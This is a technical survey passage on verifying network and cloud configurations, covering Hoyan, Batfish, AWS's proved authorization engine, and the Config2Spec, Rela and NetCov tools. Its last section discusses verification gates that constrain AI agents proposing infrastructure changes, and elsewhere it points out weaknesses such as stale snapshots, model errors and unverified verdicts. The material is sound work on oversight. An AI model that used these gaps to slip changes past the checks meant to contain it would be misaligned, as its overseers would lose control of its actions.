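Alibaba connects its data centres through a wide-area network that different engineers have extended over many years. The network doesn't have Azure's regular layers, so there is no simple rule for what each router should do. Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, simulates the whole network instead. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that work on Hoyan started in late 2017 because existing tools did not meet the team's needs. Batfish could check a snapshot in about an hour, but only for one environment. Minesweeper covers all environments but could not finish within 24 hours on even a tenth of the network.

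Hoyan combines the two approaches. It simulates the spread of routes as Batfish does, but attaches a small formula to each route that records which links it depends on. Suppose router B can learn a route from router A over a direct link a, or through router C over links b and c. B then has the route if

a ∨ (b ∧ c)

where each letter means that the link is working. No single failure makes this formula false, so B keeps its route after any one failure. If the operators only want to know about single failures, Hoyan also stops following any route that could matter only after two. This keeps the formulas small, and Hoyan doesn't have to repeat the simulation for each failure.

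The formulas also show when a result depends on timing. In a simplified case from Alibaba's network, router A could send certain traffic to an outside network through C, and router B could send it through D. Both normally preferred D. The engineers wanted to switch to C, so they added a rule that made B give priority to routes it received from A. This works if C's route reaches A first, because A then passes it on to B. If D's route arrives first, A prefers it and drops C's route, which then never reaches B. Hoyan's formulas have two solutions in this case, so the engineers can see that the outcome is uncertain.

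In 2020 the network had hundreds of routers and about a thousand updates a month. Ye and colleagues report that the rate of incidents caused by updates fell by more than half in Hoyan's second year of use. By the end of 2024, the network had more than 2,000 routers and millions of address blocks. The operators wanted results within minutes, but the original Hoyan, which ran on one server, needed more than half an hour. It ran out of memory when the team added the data centres' core routers.

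Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New Evolution of Hoyan*, divided the simulation's routes and traffic flows among many servers. This made it five times faster and able to handle tens of thousands of routers. They found it hard to check the network in modules instead, because operators would have to write constraints for each part and because the method covered only BGP, not where packets go or how much traffic each link carries. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *S2*, also built a distributed verifier, with engineers from ByteDance. They say earlier tools can't handle networks with more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes, which are common among large providers.

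### What the checks catch in production

Yuan and colleagues report that Hoyan now handles on the order of 100 requests a week and prevents on the order of 10 incidents a year. Misconfiguration once caused 56% of the network's incidents and now causes 5%. These are the company's own figures, and the share could also have fallen because other kinds of incident became more common. If the number of other incidents stayed the same, misconfiguration now causes about 96% fewer incidents than before.

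According to *Model-Based Diagnosis* (2025), another global cloud company, which the paper does not name, says that verification has greatly reduced its configuration errors and that hardware or software faults in switches now cause 66% of its network failures.

At Alibaba, reachability checks stopped most of the incidents they were designed for, and overloaded links then became one of the main problems. A change can leave every destination reachable and still send too much traffic over one link. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale*, therefore built Jingubang, which can check whether any link would pass 80% of its capacity during a change. Yuan and colleagues list 12 types of change that Hoyan has to check, and nine of them need more than a reachability property. These are some of the 12:

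| Change | Example of what the operators want |
|---|---|
| Upgrading a router's operating system | All routes stay exactly the same |
| Editing an ACL | The network blocks all matching traffic |
| Adding a router to a group | It has the same routes as the others in the group |
| Withdrawing an address block | The block disappears from every router |
| Redirecting traffic | Flows move from path A to path B, and no link becomes overloaded |

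Most of these properties compare the network before and after the change, so a fixed list of invariants can't express them. Operators have to state what each change is meant to do. Alibaba's engineers used to program such checks by hand or inspect the simulated routes themselves. The team has since designed languages for operators to write these checks.

Google has had less success with existing tools. It makes thousands of configuration changes a day to its wide-area network. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's engineers tried for several years to use Batfish on a global network with routers from different vendors, but failed. In another attempt in 2025, Batfish could not parse any of 1,500 configurations from routers in use, because all of them used features that its model doesn't support.

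Their prototype runs the router vendors' own software in an emulated network, waits until the routes settle, and gives the resulting forwarding tables to Batfish's verification engine. Starting the emulated network takes from a few minutes to tens of minutes, but later changes take effect much faster. The engine can then check every packet, though only for the environment the engineers emulated.

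## How far can the verdict be trusted?

A proof about a configuration holds for the real network or cloud service only as far as the verifier's model matches it. This match, called model fidelity, can fail because the model misdescribes a device, the verifier's code has a bug, or the snapshot leaves something out.

Whether a mismatch matters depends on the property. Let M be the set of packets that reach the example company's database in the model, and R the set that reaches it in the real network. A proof of an upper-bound property shows that M contains no forbidden packet. The same is certain to be true of R only if

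R ⊆ M

so the model must not drop anything that the real network delivers. For a lower-bound property, the model must not deliver a required packet that the real network drops. Xie and colleagues' estimates erred on the safe side in both cases. Batfish instead makes a single prediction, which can be wrong in either direction.

### Behaviour that vendors don't document

Most of Batfish's modelling errors came from combinations of settings whose effect the vendors had never documented. Two minor versions of the same router software may also treat a command differently, and the configuration text doesn't always show which version a router runs, but Brown and colleagues rarely ran into this problem.

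In one example, an engineer tells a router to apply a route map (a named list of rules for filtering or editing routes) to everything a BGP neighbour announces, but no route map of that name exists. The router might accept all the announcements or reject them all, and the vendors' manuals don't specify which. Batfish still has to model one behaviour or the other. It found the mistyped filter name on the university network Net1 only because its model, like the router, accepted every announcement when the named filter did not exist.

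Vendors also perform the same steps in different orders. Some firewalls compare their rules with a packet's original header, and others with the header after address translation. Suppose the company's gateway translates the database's public address, 203.0.113.20, into the private address 10.0.0.20. A rule that blocks packets for 203.0.113.20 protects the database only if the firewall checks the original header. Batfish's developers added steps to their general model each time they met a new order. The model became complex, and whenever they change it, they must update all the analyses that depend on it, which can introduce bugs.

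Krentsel and colleagues describe problems at Google in which the software version did matter. One new version chose routes by the wrong metric. Another time, a router from one vendor sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement that crashed the routing process on another vendor's router and caused a partial outage. These reports are compatible with the experience of Batfish's developers, because Brown and colleagues were counting errors in their model and Google was counting bugs in routers. Even a perfect model of how routers are supposed to behave will miss such bugs. In *MESSI*, Singha, Mondal and colleagues (2024) warn that errors in BGP software can have global consequences, and they present a tool that generates tests to find these errors.

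### Bugs in the verifiers

*Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) tested three network analysis tools against real router software. It generates configurations for a small network and gives them to the tool being tested and to virtual machines running Cisco's or Juniper's software. It waits until the routers' tables stop changing, then compares them with the tool's tables. It counts any difference as an error in the tool.

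Testing every configuration is impossible, since a single OSPF cost can take 65,536 values. Metha tries only the lowest value, the highest and one in between. It then chooses a set of tests in which every pair of settings appears in every combination of their values. For three settings that are each on or off, there are eight configurations, but four are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
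|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For a network of four Cisco routers, 1,794 tests covered all the pairs. When a test reveals a difference, Metha switches off groups of settings until it has the smallest set that still causes the difference, which takes about 14 more tests on average.

The 1,794 tests found 20 bugs in Batfish. The same number of random configurations, which followed the grammar but often made no sense as a network, found only 3. After several days of tests with different setups, the totals were:

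| Tool | Bugs found | Crashes | Silent errors | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | 29 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| NV, a language for modelling networks | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| C-BGP, a routing simulator | 3 | 0 | 3 | unknown |

A silent error produces a wrong table without any warning. In one of the team's examples, no other zone in a network may reach zone 51. Each zone's border router should have an ACL that blocks this traffic, but someone forgot the one in zone 10. That router also has a leftover command to announce a combined route for half of all internet addresses. The command takes effect only if the router has learned a more specific BGP route in that range. It hasn't, so a real router would ignore the command. Batfish applied it because of a route from another source, and added the accompanying rule that drops traffic in the range if it has no better route. Batfish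 therefore reported zone 51 as isolated, although traffic from zone 10 could reach it.

Another error could make a router appear to carry no traffic, so an operator might think it is safe to restart. Both verdicts would pass a verification gate.

The totals are an imperfect measure of quality. Metha can't detect when two differences come from the same flaw, so it may have counted some flaws twice. It covered only static routes, OSPF, BGP and route maps, and looked for faults that need one or two settings, so it could easily have missed those that need three. The Batfish version tested dates from 2020, and the developers have had the reports since then. But new problems keep appearing. Krentsel and colleagues counted more than 800 reports about Batfish's network model and parsers over seven years.

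### How Batfish's developers test the model

By 2019, Batfish's developers were using an emulator to look for errors in Batfish rather than waiting for users to report them. Network engineers build small networks, called labs, that use a feature in the recommended way and then in ways that deviate from it. The developers record the routers' tables and the results of ping and traceroute, and check that Batfish predicts the same. They also add data from customers' live networks, and rerun the comparison on the whole collection every day, so they soon notice if a change to Batfish's code breaks an old case.

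According to Brown and colleagues, this has greatly reduced modelling errors but doesn't guarantee that the model matches reality. It protects only against deviations an engineer thought to try. They judge it a success because users rarely report modelling problems. That is weak evidence about silent errors, since a user who receives a wrong "holds" has no reason to report anything.

The second defence compares two engines inside Batfish. One is the BDD engine, which follows sets of packets. The other follows one packet at a time, as traceroute does. The developers compare them in both directions:

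- The BDD engine computes which packets can reach each place in the network. The developers take one packet from each set, run it through the traceroute engine and check that it ends up in the same place.
- For each line of each forwarding table, they pick a random packet that matches it and let the traceroute engine find where the packet ends. The BDD engine then works backwards from there, and its result must include the place where the packet started.

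Comparing the two engines' answers has exposed errors in complex features such as address translators that track connections. But both engines start from the same forwarding tables. If Batfish computes a wrong table, as it did for zone 10, both engines will give the same wrong answer, and only a comparison with real router software can reveal the error.

Alibaba continuously compares Hoyan's predictions with its live network. Birkner and colleagues point out that this covers only situations that have already occurred on that network. In 2025, after Hoyan had been in use for years, Yuan and colleagues still listed accuracy among its challenges.

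### Repairing the model automatically

Google's prototype avoids the problem by running the vendors' software instead of a model, but each run covers only one environment. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, try to keep a model that covers all environments and have an AI coding agent correct it. For a configuration and an environment e, a trusted reference such as an emulated network supplies the actual routes r. If r# is the model's version of each route, the system asks a solver about two formulas:

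e ∧ (r = r# for every route) should have a solution

e ∧ (r ≠ r# for some route) should have none

If the first fails, the model rules out something the network does, and if the second fails, the model allows something the network doesn't do. The coding agent then edits the model and reruns all the tests, while another agent reads the new code and writes harder tests.

The system added three new routing features to a small verifier, for between $19 and $42 each. For one of them, the agents first followed the published standard and swapped two tie-breaking rules only after counterexamples showed that the reference applied them in the opposite order. Each finished model passed all of its roughly 540 to 650 tests. The team calls this "weaker than a proof" but notes that hand-written models don't come with proofs either. For two of the three features, however, the reference was Batfish instead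 of router software, so the new models could have copied any errors in how Batfish handles those features.

### Snapshots that are out of date or incomplete

Even a perfect model gives the wrong answer if its input doesn't match what is running. Batfish's users find that one common cause is a change someone makes outside the normal process. Suppose an engineer at the example company logs in to the gateway during an outage and adds a rule that lets a supplier reach the database. The company's stored files don't contain that rule, so a check that reads those files before the next change proves that the database is unreachable from the internet, even though the supplier can still reach it.

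A snapshot can also go out of date between the check and the change. Suppose the gateway has two rules, either of which is enough to protect the database. One discards internet packets with an inside source address, and the other discards all internet packets for port 5432. One engineer proposes to delete the first rule and another proposes to delete the second. If the gate checks both proposals against the current snapshot, both pass, but making both changes exposes the database. The gate has to check changes one at a time, each against the configuration that the previous change produced.

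Live tables create a similar problem on a larger scale, which Microsoft avoids by checking each router's table separately. *Flash* reports that existing verifiers can't cope with update storms, in which many table changes arrive in a short time. If a verifier falls behind, its verdict applies to tables that have since changed.

Other gaps come from data that was never collected. Each vendor exports configurations differently, so many companies rely on a mixture of custom scripts, and a device that no script covers won't appear in the model. Brown and colleagues also found that some of a network's behaviour depends on default settings that don't appear in the configuration, or on devices that the user doesn't manage. Similarly, a chain of roles can pass from one cloud account to another, and a check that has only the first account's policies can't follow it. A verifier usually can't detect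 that a device or account is missing, whereas a solver that times out returns "unknown".

### An engine with a proof of its own

Amazon has gone furthest towards closing the gap between model and reality for the code that decides access requests. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS replaced its authorization engine, which handles more than a billion requests a second for over 200 services. The old engine was a Java program that had grown for about a decade, and by 2019 the team found it hard to be sure that a change would not alter decisions for existing customers.

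They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that uses SMT solvers. First they wrote a specification, a short program that is easy to read but slow. Its central function takes a list of policies and a request, applies AWS's rule for combining allow and deny statements, and returns "allow", "explicit deny" or, if no statement matches, "implicit deny".

The team proved 52 statements about the specification, including that a matching deny statement always overrides any allow statement. They then wrote a fast version and proved that each part of it returns the same result as the specification for every input. Wildcard matching shows why a separate fast version is useful. The specification does it in about ten lines, but its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The fast version takes 220 lines, half of them only for the proof,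 and its running time grows with the square of the length.

These proofs would be little use if the specification didn't describe the behavior AWS's customers were relying on. The team therefore compared the specification with the old engine, starting with generated policies and requests. Nearly all random requests would have been denied at once, so the team wrote generators that produced requests likely to match the policies. These tests revealed 13 differences, which the team corrected.

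In 2023 AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one on real traffic, starting with 0.1% of requests and working up to all of them. Only the old engine's decisions took effect. The comparison revealed seven more differences. For example, the specification ignored milliseconds in dates because the team had assumed that nobody needed them, but the old engine used them and sometimes reached a different decision. The eighth and last version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. AWS switched over in early 2024, ran the old engine in the background for another month, found no differences and turned it off.

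All seven differences came from mistakes in the specification. A proof shows that the code matches the specification, so only the comparison with the old engine could find these mistakes.

At a billion requests a second, 10^15 requests is less than 12 days of traffic. If those requests were a random sample of future ones, finding no differences would still be consistent (at 95% confidence) with about three differences per 10^15 requests, or one every four days. A person or AI agent looking for a gap would not send a random sample of requests.

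Some parts of the system remain unproved. The team wrote about 1,500 lines that state how Java's standard libraries behave, and the proofs assume these lines are correct. The team also built its own compiler to turn Dafny into readable Java. They fixed several compiler bugs found in testing, and engineers who knew the old engine reviewed the Java code, but nobody has proved the compiler correct. The proof also does not cover Zelkova, which uses its own translation of policies into formulas. AWS now has an exact specification to compare that translation with, but a verdict from Zelkova still depends on the translation being right.

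*Cedar* describes an approach that takes less work, which AWS uses for a newer policy language. The language's developers prove properties of a formal model, write the real engine separately in another programming language, and run millions of automated tests to check that the two agree. Chakarov and colleagues argue that their method gives more assurance because they derive the running code from the proved version.

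### Why this is harder for routers

AWS first corrected its specification until it matched the old engine, then replaced that engine with code it had proved against the specification. A company that buys routers can correct its model, but it can't replace the vendors' software and usually can't read it.

The task is also simpler for an access policy. The engine takes policies and a request and returns one of three answers, and the result doesn't depend on earlier requests. A router's table depends on messages from other routers, often made by other vendors, and sometimes on the order in which those messages arrive. AWS could test its specification on the traffic of all its services because they all use the same engine. A network operator who wants a comparable test has to emulate each vendor's routers in each environment.

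Verified router software is possible if one group controls the design. Chakarov and colleagues point to SCION, an alternative design for internet routing, whose developers proved that the protocol is correct and that the router's code implements it. Their proof doesn't help a company whose network runs on Cisco and Juniper equipment. Even AWS did not manage to verify its existing Java code directly, because the verification tools of the time struggled with it, and rewriting the code took four years.

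### Finding faults and giving guarantees

Batfish's developers reply that an imperfect model can still be useful. Brown and colleagues found that even models with bugs can reveal serious errors, partly because many checks depend on only a small part of the model. Finding a reference to a filter list that doesn't exist, or two devices with the same address, requires almost no modeling of BGP. The 119 violations that the two universities' operators confirmed in 2015 support this, since a much cruder version of Batfish found them.

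There is a good case for using tools such as Batfish to find faults, even if their models of the network contain errors. When Batfish reports a violation, it supplies a packet and a path that an engineer can check against the real network. A false report takes up some of the engineer's time, but a confirmed one identifies a real fault.

The argument is much weaker for a verdict that a property holds. That verdict comes with no example to check, and one error in the wrong place can make it false, as the missing ACL in zone 10 shows. A verification gate applies changes based on such verdicts, usually without anyone rechecking them.

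How far a "holds" verdict can be trusted therefore depends on how much of the model it uses. SecGuru's comparison of an ACL with a contract depends mainly on how a router reads one list of rules. A Batfish proof that a new routing configuration keeps the internet from reaching a database depends on Batfish's parsers, its simulation of every protocol in use, the environment the operator chose and a complete list of devices. The operator can remove the dependence on the parsers and the simulation by checking the routers' actual tables, but only after the change is live.

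## Who decides which properties must hold?

Even when a verification result is true of the real network, it covers only the properties that someone specified, and working out what to specify often takes longer than running the check. Zelkova completes most checks in a fraction of a second, and Batfish can analyse a network of 2,735 devices in about five minutes. By contrast, *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a routing change at a large cloud provider that took engineers four attempts over three weeks. The engineers had a verification tool, but it didn't catch their mistakes because nobody could write down in enough detail how the whole network should behave.

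Brown and colleagues think the biggest obstacle is instead that most organisations still change their networks by hand, so they have no step at which a check could run automatically. An organisation that lets software make its changes has already solved that problem, but it still has to decide what to check.

### One sentence, four meanings

Batfish originally accepted properties as formulas in first-order logic, which most network engineers could not be expected to write. Plain English is easier to write but ambiguous. Brown and colleagues give the example "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", which has at least four meanings, depending on whether it refers to all or some of the hosts in each set.

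Suppose the example company now has two web servers, W1 and W2, and two databases, D1 and D2. Its engineers want the web servers to reach the databases. The table shows which meanings hold under three possible sets of firewall rules:

| Allowed connections | Every web server reaches every database | Some web server reaches every database | Every web server reaches some database | Some web server reaches some database |
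|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 to D1 and D2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| W1 to D1, W2 to D2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| W1 to D1 | no | no | no | yes |

If each web server needs just one database, the rules in the second row are correct. An engineer who checks that some web server reaches every database would reject those rules and accept the ones in the first row, which leave W2 without a database.

Negating a property can also go wrong. Suppose the engineers want to stop every web server from reaching any database, and they check that "every web server reaches every database" is false. All three sets of rules pass, although each lets a web server reach a database. Batfish now has separate queries for checking that a service is reachable and for checking that it is not.

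A property can also be ambiguous about whether it concerns all or some packets, and all or some paths. Senders and receivers involve the same choice, so there are 16 combinations, before considering the order of "all" and "some".

### Violations that nobody cares about

Once the meaning is clear, a check of every packet can still fail on a correct network. Brown and colleagues give three ways this can happen when the property is that host A should reach service B:

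- A sends packets with a false source address, and the nearest switch drops them.
- A sends packets from a low-numbered port, which systems normally reserve for privileged programs, and B's firewall drops them.
- A sends a packet marked as a reply to a connection that B opened. B never opens such connections, so the firewall drops the packet.

The property is false in all three cases, but the engineers don't want to change anything. They could write a more exact property that excludes these packets, but they would have to know about every such case in advance.

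Batfish narrows the search by default. For a query about whether all hosts can reach each other and the outside world, it considers only connections that face hosts or the outside, not those between routers. It guesses which connections face hosts or the outside from their addresses, their protocols and whether the configuration includes the device at the other end. It also considers only the source and destination addresses likely to occur there. Brown and colleagues say such defaults work well in a large majority of cases.

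The narrowing makes the check less complete. In the example company's original network, the packets that could reach the database from the internet had the web server's address as their source. A query that considered only likely source addresses would skip these packets and report the database as unreachable. Batfish uses different defaults for security queries, and users can override them, but Brown and colleagues don't measure how many real faults the defaults hide.

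Batfish is also designed to make the remaining violations easier to understand. Its original solver might return a counterexample with the source address 1.1.1.1, which could never occur in the user's network. The current version returns a realistic packet when possible, and also shows a packet that satisfies the property. If the two packets differ only in source port, the engineer knows that the port is the problem.

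### Properties that come with the tool

A tool's developers can choose properties that almost every user wants, so users don't have to write any. Batfish, for example, checks for duplicate addresses and missing filters, and compares the settings at both ends of a BGP session. These checks usually involve only one or two devices, so they point the engineer almost directly to the faulty line.

A built-in property is more useful when more people want it to hold. In the 2015 study of two universities, the operators confirmed that every multipath violation was undesirable, but they confirmed this for fewer than a quarter of the failure violations.

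Built-in properties also can't cover requirements particular to one organisation. No general rule can specify that the example company's database is confidential and its web server is public. A cloud provider that supplies a property also decides what its terms mean, as AWS did when it classed a bucket open to 16 million addresses as "not public".

### A list of who has access

AWS found that it could not expect all its customers to write specifications for Zelkova. Customers had to work hard to define acceptable access, and the yes-or-no answer they got did not tell them whether their definition was right. AWS therefore reversed the process, so that the tool now lists who has access and the customer decides whether each entry is acceptable.

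Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain how the tool produces a short list. In their example, a policy allows requests from the networks vpc-a and vpc-b, and also requests from the organisation o-2. A deny statement then blocks every request from vpc-b unless it comes from the organisation o-1. The policy names two networks and two organisations, so there are nine kinds of request:

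| | From o-1 | From o-2 | From any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through vpc-a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Through vpc-b | allowed | denied | denied |
| Through any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

Listing the allowed kinds one by one would take five entries. The algorithm needs only three, which AWS calls findings:

- anyone in vpc-a has access
- anyone in o-2 has access
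- anyone in both vpc-b and o-1 has access

The algorithm starts with the broadest description, "any request", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description covers. Such a request would have to come from a network and an organisation that the policy doesn't name, and the policy denies it. The algorithm therefore splits the description into four: vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2.

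The policy allows requests from vpc-a even if they come from an unnamed organisation, so "vpc-a" becomes a finding. It also allows requests from o-2 even if they come from an unnamed network, so "o-2" becomes a finding. It doesn't allow requests from vpc-b with an unnamed organisation or from o-1 with an unnamed network, so the algorithm splits those descriptions further. The only allowed case that the two findings don't cover is vpc-b together with o-1, which becomes the third finding. The search takes six questions.

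The findings cover every request that the policy allows, so a customer who accepts all of them has accepted the whole policy. They can also cover requests that the policy denies. For example, the finding "anyone in o-2" includes people in o-2 who send requests through vpc-b. Exact findings would need exceptions, and AWS decided that exceptions would make the list harder to understand.

This algorithm runs in IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019. The service reruns the analysis whenever a policy changes. Customers can archive findings about access they intended and edit the policy to resolve the others.

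Backes and colleagues tested the algorithm on 165 of the more complex policies that customers were using. For 64% of these policies, the list contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. Producing each finding took less than 430 milliseconds on average for every policy except one, where it took about 2.3 seconds. The team did not test whether people judge the findings correctly.

A list of who has access also makes it hard to notice who is missing. If a policy accidentally shuts out the web server, the service produces no finding, so the customer still needs a lower-bound property. In its original design, the service also treats everyone inside the customer's own account or organisation as trusted, so it would not produce a finding for a program in the account that has far more access than it needs.

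### Learning properties from the configuration

In older networks, the engineers who knew why a rule exists may have left. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Config2Spec*, report that operators are reluctant to write specifications and often don't know what their networks are supposed to do. Their tool infers the properties from the configuration. The user chooses how many links may fail at once, and the tool lists every property of four kinds that holds in all those cases:

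- a router can reach a block of addresses
- a router can't reach a block of addresses
- traffic from a router to a block of addresses passes through a particular device
- traffic from a router to a block of addresses is split over at least two paths

Config2Spec starts with a large set of candidate properties. It picks a combination of failures, uses Batfish to compute the resulting forwarding tables, and removes every candidate that is false there. This quickly eliminates properties that are false under many combinations. To find those that are false under only a few, the tool uses Minesweeper, which covers all the combinations at once. It switches between the two depending on which is making faster progress.

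In the team's example, a network has five routers and seven links, and at most one link may fail. Router 5 has an ACL on its link to router 2 that drops all packets for a block of addresses called p1. Router 5 can't reach p1 while its traffic for p1 takes that link. But if either of two certain links fails, the traffic takes another route that avoids the ACL, and it arrives.

Config2Spec finds ten properties of this network. They include neither "router 5 can reach p1" nor "router 5 can't reach p1", because each is false in at least one case. If the engineers added the ACL to stop router 5 from reaching p1, the property they cared about is missing from the list because their configuration doesn't guarantee it.

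Config2Spec can also infer properties from mistakes in the configuration. Operators told Birkner and colleagues that engineers often forget to remove short-term fixes, which stay in the configuration for years. The tool can't distinguish a forgotten fix from a deliberate rule. If a company used the inferred properties as a verification gate without reviewing them, the gate could block an engineer from correcting an old mistake.

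For Internet2, which had ten routers, Config2Spec found 3,962 properties that survive any single link failure. A person reviewing one a minute would need 66 hours. On a network of 158 routers with generated configurations, the tool found about 18,000 properties on average for single failures, but only about seven when up to three links could fail. The tool's slowest case, BGP configurations with up to two failures, took almost 14 hours on average.

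*Config2Spec* (Birkner, 2021) suggests comparing the inferred properties before and after a change, so that engineers have to review only the differences. The comparison covers only where packets go, so it would miss a change that makes the routing tables much larger.

### Specifying only the change

Engineers usually know what a change is supposed to do, even if they don't know everything the network does. Xu and colleagues' tool, Rela, lets them specify what should differ between two snapshots and requires everything else to stay the same.

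The change that took three weeks had a simple goal. Traffic from region A to region D was passing through region B, and the engineers wanted it to take a more direct path. Their attempts went as follows:

1. They changed the routers in region A, but the traffic didn't move. Routers in region B were giving their own route a high priority, which the engineers for region A didn't know.
2. They changed the priorities in both regions, and the traffic moved. But a typing error also diverted other traffic.
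3. They fixed the error, then noticed that the traffic they had moved was still passing through a router in region B. An old mistake in the link costs was responsible. The same detour had been there on the second attempt, but they had missed it among the other differences.
4. They corrected the path, and the change worked.

The engineers would have had to specify the correct path for each of about a million classes of traffic to catch all this from the new snapshot alone. Checking only that the new path existed and the old one was gone would have missed the diverted traffic.

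In Rela, the specification takes about ten lines. The engineers describe paths using regular expressions, the same notation that Zelkova uses for wildcards, but with routers in place of letters. If R is the intended change, Old the set of paths before it and New the set of paths after it, the tool checks that

R(Old) = New

For traffic that should not change, R leaves every path as it is, so the condition becomes Old = New. The engineers can state this without knowing the paths. Rela turns both sides of the equation into finite automata, simple machines that accept certain sequences of routers. Any path that only one automaton accepts is a counterexample.

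The ambiguity between "all" and "some" also arises here. The new path runs through groups of routers, so "move the traffic to this path" could mean that the traffic must use every possible path through those groups or just one of them. Rela has a separate command for each meaning, so the engineers have to choose between them.

Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the engineers' earlier attempts. On the first, Rela showed that the traffic hadn't moved. It also reported 17 other differences, which turned out to be harmless side effects or simulator errors, so the team added an exception for them. On the second, it reported both the detour and the diverted traffic, which would have made the third attempt unnecessary.

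### The evaluation on a large backbone

The team then wrote specifications for all the high-risk changes that the same provider's technical committee had reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. The number of changes was in the tens, but the team kept the exact number confidential. The backbone has more than 1,000 routers.

Rela could fully express what 97% of the changes were meant to do to traffic. The rest needed features Rela lacks, such as a limit on the number of paths. For 93% of the changes, the specification needed fewer than ten basic statements. Half needed only one, "nothing changes", because the engineers were reorganising the configuration and did not mean to move any traffic. Some of those changes would still have moved traffic and could have caused an outage.

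Rela checked 80% of the changes in under 20 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, and the slowest took 150 minutes. Before each check, the provider's simulator first needed 140 minutes to compute the paths in the two snapshots. These times are acceptable for a few high-risk changes, but far too long for a network that changes every few minutes.

These results show that short specifications are possible, but they don't show how many faults Rela would catch. The team members wrote the specifications themselves, based on the engineers' change requests, and ran them all on one recent snapshot because they didn't have the original snapshots. In the detailed example, they checked only traffic that had crossed the network in the previous hour. The provider's engineers prefer this because it leaves them less to inspect, but the check would miss a newly opened path that nobody had used yet.

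The person who describes the change also decides what counts as correct. If an engineer asks for the wrong change and specifies it accurately, the change will pass Rela's check. Existing faults in the network will also pass if they stay the same. Xu and colleagues therefore still see a role for invariants such as "always block SSH from outside".

### Finding what nobody checks

Engineers may overlook part of the network however they choose their properties. *Test Coverage Metrics for the Network* (Xu, Beckett and colleagues, 2021) warns that this is surprisingly easy in large networks and proposes measuring what a set of tests covers in the data plane. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to configuration files with a tool called NetCov.

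NetCov counts a configuration line as covered if a test examines it directly or examines a table entry that the line helped produce. Suppose a test checks that router R1 has a route learned from router R2. The test covers the lines that set up the session between the two routers and the line that makes R2 announce the route. It does not cover the lines of a filter on R1 for other routes.

Three tests that earlier researchers had proposed for Internet2 together covered only 26% of the configuration lines that NetCov can analyse. The tests checked that the network keeps certain routes internal, rejects announcements for private addresses, and prefers routes from its customers.

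NetCov showed that one shared filter had five rules for rejecting announcements, but the tests covered only the rule about private addresses. The team added a test for the other four rules and two more tests for other gaps, which raised coverage to 43% of the configuration lines. Another 28% of the lines could never take effect because they defined things like policies that no router used.

More tests don't necessarily mean better coverage. On an artificial data centre with 80 routers, each of three tests covered 81% or 82% of the lines, but all three together covered only about 85%. They checked different behaviour but relied on mostly the same lines.

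Even a test that examined every entry in Internet2's forwarding tables would cover only 41% of the configuration. Many of the other lines matter only after a failure or when a neighbouring network announces a different route.

Coverage doesn't show whether the tests require the right behavior. A test that requires the database to be reachable from the internet covers the same firewall rule as one that forbids it. Xu and colleagues therefore call high coverage necessary but not sufficient for a good set of tests.

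Coverage can also become outdated. In slides titled *The bane of network operations*, Mahajan, who also worked on Batfish, Rela and NetCov, points out that networks evolve instead of following a fixed design. When a network changes, its engineers must work out which old tests still matter and whether any test covers the new behaviour.

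## What would a check on every change guarantee about an AI agent?

If every change must pass verification before it takes effect, the infrastructure always satisfies the chosen invariants, whatever an AI agent proposes. This guarantee covers the configuration, not the agent's aims. It also depends on several conditions that are easy to break.

### From proposal to applied change

Suppose the example company puts an agent in charge of its gateway and access policies. The gate handles each change in four steps:

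1. The agent submits a proposed change, such as an edit to the firewall rule. It has no password or key that would let it make the change itself.
2. The gate adds the edit to the current configuration to get the proposed snapshot. If the edit affects routing, the verifier also computes the new forwarding tables.
3. The verifier checks every invariant on that snapshot, including those that seem to have nothing to do with the edit.
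4. If all the invariants hold, a separate program applies the change. Otherwise the configuration stays as it was, and the agent gets a counterexample and can try again.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, calls this boundary a "verification wall". *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the agent can only make proposals and a program called a broker makes all the changes. The design's gate relies on policy rules, reviewers and human approval, and can also take formal proofs as evidence.

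A gate could instead check the agent's whole plan before work begins, but it would have to check each new plan if the agent changed course. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents on long tasks often change their plans after a failure or a new observation.

### Amazon's custom policy checks

AWS sells a ready-made part for such a gate. Since 2023, IAM Access Analyzer, the service that lists who has access, has offered custom policy checks that customers can build into their deployment pipeline, the programs that test and install each change. If a policy passes, deployment continues, and if it fails, developers can revise it, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023).

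The main check, CheckNoNewAccess, compares two policies in the way Zelkova does. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop virtual machines whose "Owner" tag matches their user name. As a formula, it is

E = (a = start ∨ a = stop) ∧ owner = user

Suppose an agent proposes to remove the permission to start machines:

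N = (a = stop) ∧ owner = user

No request satisfies N ∧ ¬E, so the check returns PASS and the gate accepts the edit. In AWS's own example, the new version keeps both actions but drops the condition on the owner:

N = (a = start ∨ a = stop)

Now a request by Alice to stop Bob's machine satisfies N ∧ ¬E, so the check returns FAIL and the gate blocks the edit. The check's response identifies a statement in the policy but has no field for a concrete request, so it gives the agent less information than a network verifier's counterexample would.

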